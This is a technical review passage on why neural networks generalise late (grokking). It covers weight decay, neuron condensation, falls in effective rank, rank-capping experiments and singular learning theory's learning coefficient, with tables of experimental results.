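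Xu, Lin and colleagues use the residual to explain neuron condensation, in which many hidden units come to share a few directions. In their network, unit k takes a number x and adds aₖ·max(wₖx + bₖ, 0) to the output. Its direction is the angle of the vector (wₖ, bₖ), and its amplitude is |aₖ| times the length rₖ of that vector. Units with the same direction compute proportional features, so a wide network can behave like a much narrower one.

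Decay shrinks (wₖ, bₖ) without turning it. The turning comes from the residual, through the function

q(θ) = average over the examples of e·max(x cos θ + sin θ, 0).

The function q measures how the residual correlates with the output of a unit at angle θ. Units with positive aₖ turn towards troughs of q, and units with negative aₖ turn towards its peaks. For a fixed residual and n examples, q has at most 4n peaks and troughs, as long as the residual has some effect on every unit that responds to the data. Xu, Lin and colleagues divide training into fitting, shrinking and turning, and prove results about each stage under separate assumptions.

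For the fitting stage, they assume large initial weights and distinct inputs. As the number of units grows, the time the residual takes to reach the value in the formula shrinks to zero, and so does the relative change in the kernel during that time. The network therefore fits its data in the kernel regime.

Decay then shrinks the kernel roughly as exp(−2λt), so the residual, and with it q, grows as exp(2λt). The proof covers a limited number of decay times, provided that no unit switches on or off for any training example, that |aₖ| and rₖ remain comparable, and that q and its slope are small compared with λ at every active unit's direction. This growth cannot continue indefinitely. When |aₖ| and rₖ are equal, a unit in a trough stops shrinking once q there reaches −λ/2, because the loss gradient then exactly offsets decay.

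The proof for the turning stage assumes that |aₖ| and rₖ are already equal, which is a reasonable idealisation because decay balances them as it does a and b in y = abx. The proof also assumes that a group of units starts within an angle d < 90° of a trough, and that the trough stays at least R deep and moves slowly enough. The largest angle between two units in the group then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2R cos(d)t). With R close to λ/2, this guaranteed rate is about λ cos(d), so turning, like shrinking, happens on the time scale of decay.

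No theorem covers all three stages, so the evidence linking them is experimental. In the main experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned four points from a function made of two ReLU units, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, giving a decay time of 10,000 steps. The training loss was lowest at step 447, which is consistent with the prediction that the residual grows as the kernel shrinks. Amplitudes levelled off near step 16,000, when the directions were still spread out. By step 80,000, all the units that responded to at least one training point had gathered into tight groups, two of them dominant, and the learned function was close to the target. Units that responded to none of the points kept their directions while their weights decayed toward zero.

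A network with the same large initial weights but no decay fitted the points quickly and did not condense. One with small initial weights and no decay formed the same two dominant groups but fitted more slowly. Decay can therefore lead to condensation but is not required for it. With three more complicated targets, large initial weights and decay again led to condensation, but into more directions than the targets contained. The theory does not show that the shared directions are the right ones.

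Condensation is also different from a fall in rank. Each unit here has only two input parameters, wₖ and bₖ, so the first-layer matrix has rank at most 2 before and after condensation. With many inputs, gathering all the units into a few directions would lower the rank to at most the number of directions. Xu, Lin and colleagues saw rows of the query and key matrices align in a two-layer transformer trained with λ = 0.8 but not in one trained without decay. They ran each setting only once, and their theory does not cover transformers.

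### Slow movement without decay

Forces other than weight decay can also move a network after it has fitted its data. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) reports that, near a set of solutions, Adam without weight decay drifts towards those where the square roots of the loss's curvatures along the individual weights have a smaller sum. The analysis does not extend to AdamW, but a network trained with AdamW may drift because of both this effect and weight decay, so a change after fitting is not by itself evidence that decay caused it.

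Boursier and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, grokking could not occur in regression without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob analyse a counterexample, a model that groks under squared error without weight decay (λ = 0). When the model has as many nuisance features as training examples, the weights on those features settle very slowly, which further delays generalisation after the model has learned the useful feature.

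### Is there a trigger?

In the two-phase theorem, weight decay acts from the first step, so no separate event starts the drift. In y = abx, the imbalance a² − b² shrinks at the same rate before and after the network fits the data. The drift becomes visible once the faster fitting phase has ended. Kim notes that a sudden jump in test accuracy needs a further explanation, because the drift is smooth.

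In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), Yongzhong Xu trained two small transformers with AdamW, one to track the depth of nested brackets and the other to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. All the runs with weight decay λ = 1 grokked, and none without decay did. Xu identified the direction in which the attention weights moved most over five consecutive updates, and measured how much the gradient and decay parts of the AdamW updates each contributed to the movement along it.

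Before grokking, the gradient supplied 97.6 per cent of the movement along this direction (measured by squared size) in the bracket network and 88.7 per cent in the command network. At grokking, its share fell to 5.3 and 0.2 per cent. The two parts pushed the same way along this direction but opposed each other along weaker ones. Xu describes this alignment as the signature of the transition.

The small gradient share is consistent with Musat's result that decay alone moves a network along the set of solutions that fit its data. The timing agrees less well, because in the theory decay takes over when fitting ends rather than at grokking. The change also did not last in the bracket network, where the gradient again supplied 87 per cent of the movement late in training. The runs without decay cannot test whether alignment between the gradient and decay matters, because they have no decay component.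 Xu acknowledges that alignment may be a consequence of a deeper cause of grokking.

Xu also removed the two leading directions from the grokked bracket network's attention weights, which lowered accuracy by about 58 percentage points, while removing random directions had no effect. Yet small movements along the leading direction hardly changed the outputs. He concludes that the network depends on the orientation of this direction but not on where its weights lie along it. The drop in accuracy may have a simpler explanation. The decay part of an update points opposite to the weight vector, so a direction that decay dominates probably overlaps with that vector. Removing it would then delete much of the weights, while removing a random direction would not.

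The most direct evidence comes from changing the weight decay coefficient, λ, after the bracket network had grokked. With decay removed, the weight norm ended at 40.4, compared with 15.3 when λ stayed at 1, but accuracy was 97.3 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent. Decay was therefore keeping the norm small, but the learned solution could persist without it. Because λ was changed after grokking, the experiment cannot show what started the transition. Testing this would require changing λ, or the alignment itself, between fitting and grokking.

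## Does the fall in rank cause delayed generalisation?

On the evidence so far, the fall in rank probably does not cause delayed generalisation. Where researchers have timed both changes closely, rank falls mostly during or after the rise in test accuracy. Limiting rank from the start of training does not make grokking happen earlier, and some networks grok with almost no fall in rank. The evidence is incomplete, however, because none of the studies blocked the fall in a transformer that had already memorised its data.

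### The case for a causal role

The causal view starts from the idea that two circuits compete, where a circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one computation. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer converted each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combined them using trigonometric identities. The researchers divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then forms the trigonometric circuit alongside the memorised answers. In the final phase, cleanup, weight decay removes the memorising components and test accuracy jumps.

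Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed circuit efficiency as the reason for the takeover. The general circuit takes longer to learn, but it gives the correct answer the same score with smaller weights. Suppose memorising needs 3 units of squared weight for each unit of score and the general circuit needs 1. A total score of 10 then needs 30 units from memorising alone or 10 from the general circuit alone. Any mixture needs an amount in between, so weight decay pushes towards producing the whole score with the general circuit.

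That circuit also needs few directions. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, about four frequencies held 90 per cent of the power in the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector. Each frequency takes two directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so four frequencies take about eight. A table of 2,822 memorised sums does not reduce to a few directions in this way.

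The strongest causal view holds that the fall in rank forces the network to generalise. Weight decay acts on products of weight matrices much like a nuclear-norm penalty, so it keeps pushing them towards lower rank. On this view, the rank eventually becomes too low to hold a memorised table of the training data, and the network has to switch to a generalising circuit that needs fewer directions.

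Yunis reads grokking as memorisation followed by generalisation as weight decay pushes the rank down, which is close to saying that the fall in rank causes the delayed generalisation. In his modular-addition transformer and his handwritten-digit network, the drop in validation loss coincided with a fall in effective rank across all the weight matrices. The digit network matters because it has no known trigonometric circuit that would lead us to expect low rank.

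But the same curves would appear if the takeover by the general circuit both raised test accuracy and lowered rank, with neither change causing the other. Separating these explanations requires more finely timed measurements, networks that memorise without grokking, and experiments that change rank directly.

### The order of events in a transformer

Mehendale and Chopra's 29 transformers that grokked had all memorised their data by step 250, but they grokked anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This spread makes them well suited to studying the timing of the fall in rank. If memorisation set off the fall after a fixed delay, the falls would cluster around one step.

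Mehendale and Chopra tracked the matrix W_in, which feeds the 512 hidden units of the transformer's feed-forward block. Its effective rank fell twice. The first fall came from the decay of the random starting matrix, about 2 per cent of which was left by step 4,000, or four decay times. Effective rank then levelled off at about 60 per cent of its starting value, whether or not the network was about to grok.

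The second fall followed grokking closely. On average, it was steepest 905 steps after the network reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and the two times had a correlation of 0.99. The time of steepest fall varied by about 500 steps relative to grokking and by about 4,200 relative to memorisation. Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 of the 29 networks only after settling on this measure, and in those the lag averaged 850 steps.

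A fall begins before its steepest point, so the full order of events matters. The table includes two losses that Nanda and colleagues devised, both computed on the training pairs. One uses only the parts of the output at the general circuit's main frequencies, so it drops as that circuit forms. The other removes those parts, so it rises as the memorising components disappear.

| Event | Average step, relative to 95% test accuracy |
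|---|---|
| Loss using only the general circuit's frequencies is halfway down | −1,966 |
| Second fall in the effective rank of W_in begins | −1,888 |
| Loss without those frequencies is halfway up | −1,026 |
| Number of W_in's directions that the outputs depend on is halfway down | −862 |
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank of W_in falls fastest | +905 |

Test accuracy already averaged 34 per cent when the second fall in rank began, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. It had passed 10 per cent by then in 28 of the 29 networks. The general circuit was therefore already producing correct answers to some new sums. Mehendale and Chopra date the start of the fall from the point where it reaches a fifth of its top speed, so a slower decline could have begun earlier.

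When test accuracy reached 95 per cent, 63 per cent of the second fall in rank had yet to happen. Weight decay itself may explain much of this lag, because with a decay time of 1,000 steps, a direction can still count towards the effective rank well after the network has stopped using it.

This order is evidence against the idea that a fall in rank starts generalisation. It is weaker evidence about the final stage, because the memorising components fade and the outputs come to depend on fewer directions while test accuracy is still rising. Removing those components could well help the network get the remaining unseen sums right. If so, the removal of a competing circuit would be the cause, and lower rank would be one of its effects.

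### Networks that memorise without grokking

Networks that memorise but never generalise help test whether memorising under weight decay is enough to lower rank. In seven such transformers studied by Mehendale and Chopra, the effective rank of W_in fell by 15 to 23 per cent between step 4,000 and the end of training, compared with about 60 per cent in the networks that grokked.

Six of the seven networks that did not grok are imperfect controls because they had weaker decay than those that did. The three runs with λ = 0.1 might have grokked later, since their 25,000 steps covered only 2.5 decay times and the fastest network at λ = 1 took 6.5 decay times to grok. These three runs also retained about two-thirds of their starting weights at step 4,000, so some of their fall in rank came from the continuing decay of the initial random matrix. The seventh network is a fair comparison because it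 had λ = 1, like those that grokked. Its effective rank fell by 15 per cent, but this is only one run.

Because the networks grokked at widely different times, a better comparison is between networks at the same step. At step 12,500, 20 of the 29 networks had grokked, although all had trained under the same decay. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many singular directions of W_in held 99 per cent of its summed squared singular values. The average was 32 in the networks that had grokked and 72 in the nine that had not. In the one network that never grokked, it was 86. At step 5,000, before any network had grokked, the average was 74 in the networks that later grokked, and the count was 75 in the one that never did.

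These counts make it unlikely that decay steadily lowers rank until the network crosses some threshold and generalises. The networks that had not yet generalised at step 12,500 had about as many directions as they all had at step 5,000, even though 7.5 decay times had passed in between.

The query matrix W_Q shows why such controls are necessary. It had rank 4 at the end of training in every network, whether or not the network grokked. The transformer has four attention heads and produces its answer at the last position, which always holds the equals sign. Each head therefore uses a single query vector, and the gradient supports only one direction per head. A researcher who looked only at W_Q in a network that grokked could easily mistake this effect of the architecture for a sign of generalisation.

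### Directions for predictions and directions for outputs

Effective rank may count directions in a matrix that the network hardly uses. A common test is to delete the weakest singular directions and see how many must remain to preserve accuracy. That number depends on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of a wrong one. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.1, deletions can change each by 0.2 without changing the answer, but if they are 0.31 and 0.29, a change of 0.02 in each can reverse their order. As margins grow, the network therefore seems to need fewer directions, even if its outputs depend on as many as before.

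Mehendale and Chopra added a second count that does not depend on the margin: the fewest leading directions that keep the outputs within 10 per cent of their original values. Three thousand steps before the transformers grokked, this count ranged from 27 to 53 across the four matrices tested. It had fallen to between 11 and 17 when test accuracy reached 95 per cent, and it ended between 8 and 13. The final counts based on accuracy were almost the same, so large margins do not explain this compression.

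In their single-hidden-layer network trained with squared error, the number of directions needed for accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 out of 128 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, just after grokking. The number needed for the outputs stayed at about 122, compared with 116 in an untrained network. The typical margin rose from 0.1 to 0.47 over the same period, so the network became more confident in its answers without using fewer directions to compute them.

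The network kept so many frequencies because it was trained with squared error. The target output is 1 for the right answer and 0 for each of the other 96, and this spike contains every frequency in equal amounts. Leaving out one frequency changes the outputs by about 14 per cent, more than the test allows. With cross-entropy, the right answer only has to score well above the rest, and a few frequencies are enough for that.

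The effective rank of this network's first matrix rose slightly during grokking, to about 116. It did not fall 1 per cent below its peak until about 6,400 steps after the network reached 95 per cent test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra found the same order of events in all 15 runs, and in 30 more on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. Here the fall in rank came too late to cause generalisation.

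The late fall in effective rank comes from the growth of the leading singular values, not from weight decay. Decay limits that growth, so stronger decay makes the fall smaller. The fall was 14.9 per cent without decay, 9.7 per cent at λ = 0.01 and 0.5 per cent at λ = 0.1. The networks with λ = 0.1 still grokked, at about step 13,400 on average, and their effective rank barely fell as training continued to step 100,000.

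The growth comes from the constant ε in AdamW's update, −η·m/(√v + ε). After grokking, the gradients are so small that √v is below ε for nearly every weight, so the update becomes roughly −(η/ε)m. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this is gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 100,000. When Mehendale and Chopra continued three of the networks from step 20,000 with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1,000, effective rank rose to about 118 instead of falling to 105. Optimiser settings thus determine whether this kind of compression happens, and test accuracy is 100 per cent either way.

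Their most informative result about weight decay comes from training the same architecture with cross-entropy. The table gives averages over five runs at each setting, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| λ | Step at which the network grokked | Directions the outputs need just after grokking | Directions the outputs need at the end | Effective rank at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 120 | 70 | 71 |
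| 0.03 | 4,500 | 120 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 120 | 118 | 116 |

Raising λ tenfold made grokking happen more than four times sooner, yet it left the first matrix with a higher final rank. Just after grokking, the outputs needed about 120 directions at every setting of λ. Weight decay must therefore speed up generalisation in this network in some way other than lowering the rank of that matrix. One candidate is the slow shrinking of the weights that begins once the network has fitted the data, since a matrix's norm can fall while its rank stays the same.

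This result does not contradict the circuit efficiency explanation, which concerns the size of the weights rather than their rank. At least for this architecture, however, the table contradicts the further claim that weight decay produces grokking by reducing rank.

### Forcing low rank from the start

If low rank drove generalisation, a network restricted to low rank from the start should grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W can never exceed r during training. The transformer's final solution uses about 13 directions of W_in and eight of the embedding matrix W_E, so setting r to 16 or more still allows that solution.

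However, factorising a matrix does more than limit its rank. Training updates A and B rather than W directly, which changes the size and direction of each step in W, and weight decay on the two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. A fair comparison therefore needs a control that is factorised in the same way, but with r large enough not to restrict the rank.

In the single-hidden-layer network trained with squared error, factorisation made grokking faster, but capping the rank at 32 reduced the speed-up. The ordinary network grokked at about step 12,500, the factorised network without a cap at about step 1,700, and the factorised network with the cap at about step 4,100. Without the uncapped control, the capped network's threefold speed-up over the ordinary one would have looked like an effect of low rank.

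The next table gives the results for the transformer, with five runs at each setting. The average step covers only the runs that grokked.

| Highest rank allowed | W_in: runs that grokked | W_in: average step | W_E: runs that grokked | W_E: average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (factorised control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 |
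| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

None of the caps on W_in clearly sped up grokking, and tighter caps made it less reliable. For W_E, 15 of the 20 capped runs failed to grok. The lower averages in some capped rows are not evidence of faster grokking, since they may exclude the slowest runs.

With only five runs per setting, these results are quite uncertain. For W_in, the cap of 32 changed the average by 250 steps, with a standard error of about 3,150, so an effect of several thousand steps in either direction remains possible. A cap of 32 on W_E also did much worse than a cap of 24, which is odd. Some failures may be due to the time limit. If these runs stopped at step 25,000 like the main ones, a run that generalised more than about 7,000 steps after the control average of 18,050 would have counted as a failure.

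The control transformer, which had a factorised W_in, grokked at step 14,100 on average, compared with 10,500 for the ordinary one. Mehendale and Chopra suggest that the slowdown comes from the nuclear-norm penalty on the factorised matrix, which is strong at λ = 1. If they are right, extra pressure towards low rank hindered grokking even without a cap.

They also added a nuclear-norm penalty directly to the first matrix of the squared-error network. With a coefficient of 10⁻⁷, its effective rank had dropped to 79 by step 11,500, compared with 116 without the penalty. Yet grokking came later, at step 16,200 instead of 12,700. Penalties three or more times as strong prevented the network from learning. This network's solution uses most of the available directions, so a delay is less surprising here than in the transformer.

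Together, the results from the caps and the penalty show that low rank is not enough to trigger early generalisation. The capped matrices in the transformer ended with an effective rank of 8 to 12, as did their controls. The caps therefore had most effect early in training, when an unrestricted network uses more directions than its final solution needs. These extra directions may help gradient descent find the general circuit, even though the circuit does not use them afterwards.

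### Brackets, commands and several tasks at once

Modular addition might be a special case. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) measured attention matrices in transformers trained on his bracket and command tasks. For each task, he compared three networks trained with λ = 1, which grokked, with three trained without weight decay, which did not.

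Xu tracked the gap between the two largest singular values of W_Q. In the bracket networks, the top three singular values started between 1.34 and 1.39, and the gap grew from about 0.03 to as much as 1.89. In one bracket network, the second singular value was below 0.001 by step 20,000, so W_Q was nearly rank one. In the command networks, the gap grew from 0.03 to between 0.19 and 0.62. In both tasks, the gap was still small when the network grokked, and it kept widening long afterwards. Xu concludes that weight decay reduces the rank of a network that has already generalised.

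The decay time supports him, because the command networks generalised long before decay could have removed their random starting directions. Their learning rate was 0.0001, so their decay time was 10,000 steps, and they reached 95 per cent test accuracy between steps 2,500 and 4,000. Decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights only to between 67 and 78 per cent of their original size by then.

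The networks without decay are weaker evidence. Their spectra remained flat, with gaps below 0.14 in the bracket task and 0.033 in the command task. But these networks differed from the others both in having no decay and in not generalising. Without decay, nothing erases the random initial weights, so one would expect a flat spectrum whatever the network has learnt. Separating the effects would require networks that grok without decay or fail to grok with it.

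The timing also varies between tasks. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports that in modular arithmetic the two leading singular values of the attention matrices are nearly equal before grokking, and that one comes to dominate as the network generalises. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) says the gap between these values opens before generalisation in networks that learnt two or three modular operations at once, and calls this a necessary precursor.

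One of those three-task networks makes it hard to tie generalisation to any particular spectrum. It used the same attention matrices for all three tasks, but grokked multiplication at step 17,900, the sum of two squares at step 24,800 and addition at step 30,500. The gap was still opening when the network grokked multiplication and was wide by the time it grokked addition. When the network first generalised on multiplication, it was still failing on the other two tasks with the same spectrum.

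The multi-task study also contains an apparent counterexample to low rank. Xu subtracted the starting matrices from the grokked ones and kept only the strongest directions of the difference. Accuracy was at chance, about 1 per cent, with 64 of the 128 directions and above 99 per cent with all 128. He concludes that the weight changes have no low-rank structure.

This does not show that the weights have high rank. At every non-zero λ that Xu used, the two-task networks took about eight decay times or more to grok, by which point decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights to less than 0.1 per cent of their size. The difference is therefore roughly the final matrix minus the whole random starting matrix, and this difference has full rank even if the final matrix has rank one. Keeping 64 directions of the difference and adding the starting matrix back leaves much of the random matrix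 in the network, so the test would probably fail even for a low-rank solution. Applying the same truncation to the final weights, as Mehendale and Chopra did, would show whether the solution is low-rank.

Xu did find low-dimensional structure in the path of training, and could rebuild the grokked networks from three to ten directions in the space of all 300,000 or so parameters. But such a path can still end at full-rank matrices, because a single direction in parameter space can be a full-rank change to a matrix, such as adding a multiple of the identity matrix.

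He also weakened the part of the gradient that lay outside these main directions of movement. In a three-task network, removing 10 per cent or more of it prevented grokking within 60,000 steps. A two-task network failed to grok when 10 to 25 per cent was removed, but grokked when 50 per cent was removed. This result is hard to explain and comes from a single random seed. The experiment restricts the updates rather than the rank of the matrices, but like the rank caps, it provides no evidence that confining a network to fewer directions helps it to generalise.

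### The missing experiment

Mehendale and Chopra's caps act from the first step, before the network has learnt anything. The view that falling rank causes delayed generalisation concerns a fall that happens later, after the network has memorised its data. None of these studies changed rank between memorisation and generalisation while holding everything else fixed.

One version of the experiment would start from a transformer at step 5,000, which has memorised the training pairs but not grokked, delete the weaker directions of W_in, and then continue training without a cap on rank. If grokking came sooner than after deleting an equal number of random directions, low rank would have some causal effect on grokking. Deleting directions also lowers the norm of the matrix, so the control would have to lower the norm by the same amount.

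The reverse test would keep rank high through the transition while letting decay shrink the overall norm as usual. Stopping the weaker singular values from falling would keep rank high, but those directions probably hold the memorised answers. This would preserve the competing circuit, which could then cause a failure to grok whether or not rank matters. A cleaner test would let the memorising directions decay and replace them with random ones of the same size, chosen to have little effect on the outputs. If the transformer still grokked at the usual time, the fall in rank would be unnecessary in the transformer, as it already appears to be in the single-hidden-layer network.

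## What does singular learning theory say about the compressed solution?

According to singular learning theory, low-rank solutions have an advantage that does not depend on the size of their weights. When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller learning coefficient c has more weight settings near it that fit almost as well. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all weight settings, so it favours this solution. The theory does not describe how SGD or Adam moves through those settings, so on its own it cannot explain when a network compresses.

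### Free energy

In this section, L is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data, and n is the number of training examples. The learning coefficient c measures how fast the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of a solution's loss shrinks as ε decreases. This volume is proportional to ε^c times (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is called the multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, these settings form an ellipsoid and c = d/2. With 18 parameters, c is 9, so a tenfold cut in ε shrinks the volume by a factor of a billion. If c is 4 instead, the same cut shrinks it by a factor of only about 10,000.

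The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the integral of e^(−nL) over the region, weighted by the prior, which is the learner's belief before it sees any data. The posterior probability of the region, its probability given the data, is proportional to e^(−F). Only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best contribute much to the integral, and their volume is proportional to n^(−c). This gives Watanabe's formula, which *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates:

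F ≈ nL + c log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The first term grows faster than the second, so a simpler solution can be favored on a small dataset but not on a large one. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but a c that is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, A's loss term is 10 higher and its complexity term is 69 lower, so A is favored. With 10,000 examples, its loss term is 100 higher and its complexity term is 92 lower, so B is favored. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples. If both solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller c is favored once n is large enough.

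Grokking seems to fit the case of equal loss, because the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data. But n is fixed during a training run, so the formula cannot explain the delay before generalisation. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use c only to rank the solutions and attribute the timing of the move between them to the optimiser.

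The learning coefficient c also differs from the norm of the weights because it stays the same under any analytic change of coordinates with an analytic inverse. In the model y = abx with a true slope of 1, c is ½ everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the drift along this curve under weight decay lowers the norm but leaves c unchanged.

### Two 3-by-3 matrices

Suppose a model predicts y = ABᵀx with noise of variance 1, where A and B are d-by-d matrices and the inputs vary in every direction. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives an exact formula for c in linear networks of any depth. If the true matrix has rank r, the formula for two square factors reduces to

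c = r(2d − r)/2 + 3(d − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 when d − r is odd. The first term is half the number of independent ways in which a rank-r matrix can vary. The rest is the cost of keeping the unused parts of A and B from adding anything to the product. The table gives the values for d = 3.

| True rank | Cost of the rank-r product | Cost of the unused parts | c | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
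| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |

A regular model with 18 parameters would have c = 9. A single 3-by-3 weight matrix is a regular model with nine parameters, so its c is 4.5 at every rank. As with the penalty on squared weights, only the product of two matrices gives low rank an advantage.

The lower-rank solution has only a small advantage. Between ranks 1 and 3, c differs by 0.5, so at n = 10,000 the free energy differs by 0.5 × 9.21, or about 4.6. If both solutions fitted equally well, the rank-1 solution would be about 100 times as probable. The difference is only 0.00046 per example, however. With uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, leaving out a singular value σ raises the loss by σ²/2, so the rank-3 solution would have the lower free energy once the square root of the sum of the squared missing singular values exceeded about 0.03.

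This is only a rough scale, because the formula leaves out terms that do not grow with n, and these could easily be as large as 4.6. Each c also applies only if the true matrix has the stated rank. If the true matrix has rank 3, a rank-1 setting is a saddle point of the loss, not a minimum.

Even so, weight decay and Bayesian learning can favour different ranks. For a target with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, decay with λ = 0.5 removes the third value however much data there is. Dropping it raises the loss by 0.02 per example, or 200 in total at n = 10,000. Ranks 2 and 3 have the same c, and the multiplicity term favours rank 2 by only about 2.2, so a Bayesian learner would keep the third direction.

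A wide network that computes a low-rank matrix is still more complex than a narrow network that computes the same matrix. For two 100-by-100 factors, c is 5,000 at full rank and about 3,990 at rank 10. A network with ten hidden units that computes the same rank-10 matrix has c = 950, because it has no surplus hidden units whose contribution must stay near zero.

The value of c also depends on how the factors produce the matrix. If A is invertible, changes in B alone can produce any small change in the product, so for 3-by-3 factors c is 4.5 whatever the product's rank. The table gives the smallest value of c over all the settings that fit. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, bounds this minimum from above with the value at a single setting that fits. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that linear networks reach the minimum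 where the ranks of the factors are as low as the product allows.

Weight decay leads to such a point. It balances the factors until AᵀA = BᵀB, which forces A and B to have the same rank. Suppose a network starts with a large random A and learns a rank-1 matrix mostly by changing B. Its c is 4.5 when it first fits the data. As decay erases the unused part of A, the network approaches a solution with c = 4. In this model, the compression phase therefore lowers the learning coefficient without any Bayesian sampling.

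### Weight decay as a prior or as part of the loss

Many accounts treat weight decay as a Gaussian prior. Such a prior with variance v adds ‖w‖²/(2v) to the free energy, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This term does not grow with n. Aoyagi proves that c does not depend on the prior, as long as the prior is positive at the solution.

A weight decay penalty adds nλ‖w‖²/2 instead, which matches the prior's term only if λ = 1/(nv), or 0.0001 for v = 1 and n = 10,000. If λ stays fixed while the dataset grows, the penalty grows in proportion to the data, so its influence does not fade as a prior's would. The penalty is then part of the loss, and the penalised loss has its own learning coefficient.

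In y = abx with a true slope s above λ, the penalised loss has a minimum at a = b = √(s − λ). The curvature there is 2(s − λ) in the direction that raises both weights equally and 2λ in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Without decay, one weight can be scaled up and the other scaled down to match without changing the loss. Decay removes this freedom, and the learning coefficient c rises from ½ to 1, the value for a regular model with two parameters.

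If s is below λ, decay removes the mode and the minimum is at the origin, with curvatures λ + s and λ − s. Both are positive, so c is again 1. Without the penalty, the curvatures there are s and −s, which makes the origin a shallow saddle. If s is zero, both vanish and the data loss is flat to second order in every direction. Decay moves the weights to a more degenerate point of the data loss by adding a penalty that is not degenerate there.

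For two 3-by-3 factors A and B, decay still allows one freedom, because rotating their columns together changes neither the product nor the penalty. The last column below comes from counting the directions that stay flat, and holds as long as no singular value of the target exactly equals λ.

| Rank | c for the data loss alone | Flat directions left under decay | c for the penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
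| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

The low-rank solution has the smaller learning coefficient c under the data loss but the larger c under the penalised loss. The claim that weight decay leads to solutions with a smaller c can therefore be true only of the data loss. Which loss determines c for a given dataset depends on nλ. When nλ is about 1, the penalty acts like an ordinary prior and the data loss determines c. When nλ is much larger, the penalised loss determines it.

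### Reading degeneracy from the Fisher matrix

Shirodkar looks for degeneracy in the Fisher matrix F, without computing volumes. Suppose the weights approach a setting that fits exactly along a direction u, and let t be the remaining distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution, falls as t^(2k) for some whole number k, called the order of the direction. Shirodkar proves that uᵀFu falls as t^(2(k−1)).

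The proof expands the log-probability of the data in powers of t. If the divergence falls as t^(2k), every term before t^k must vanish. The derivative therefore starts at t^(k−1), and the Fisher term is the average of the square of this derivative.

| Order k | Divergence | Fisher term uᵀFu | Contribution to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary direction) | t² | constant | 1/2 |
| 2 | t⁴ | t² | 1/4 |
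| 3 | t⁶ | t⁴ | 1/6 |

On a log-log plot, the slope of the Fisher term against t is 2(k − 1), so a slope of 2 means k = 2. The theorem assumes that the Fisher matrix stays positive in all other directions and that moving in those directions cannot reproduce the leading effect of moving along u.

The model y = abx with a true slope of 0 shows why these conditions matter. At the origin, c is 1/2, but the path a = b = t suggests a contribution of 1/4 because the Fisher term falls as t² along it. Two lines of solutions, a = 0 and b = 0, cross at the origin, and this path approaches both at once. Shirodkar handles crossings by approaching one line at a time. With b held at a small fixed value, the Fisher term for a stays constant as a shrinks. Each line therefore has order 1, which gives the correct c of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2.

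The accumulation phase has no such slope to measure, because t is not going to zero. But a single checkpoint from the compression phase can be enough. The theorem works in both directions, so researchers can start near the singular solution, move the weights outwards along u and watch the Fisher term grow. This still requires a dead direction, which Shirodkar regards as a product of compression. Researchers can measure effective rank in either phase, because it doesn't require the weights to approach a solution.

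Fisher estimates from ordinary training runs can mislead even during compression. Most software estimates the Fisher matrix from the gradients of the training loss, which shrink in every direction as the residual shrinks. In a two-layer network with noiseless targets, this changes the first layer's fitted exponent from 2 to 6. The points still lie on a straight line, so a good fit does not show that the exponent is right. Weight decay adds another ambiguity because it can make the Fisher term vanish even in a direction that the data support. In y = abx, for example, this happens when the true slope s is small but not zero and λ is above s, because decay then takes both weights to the origin.

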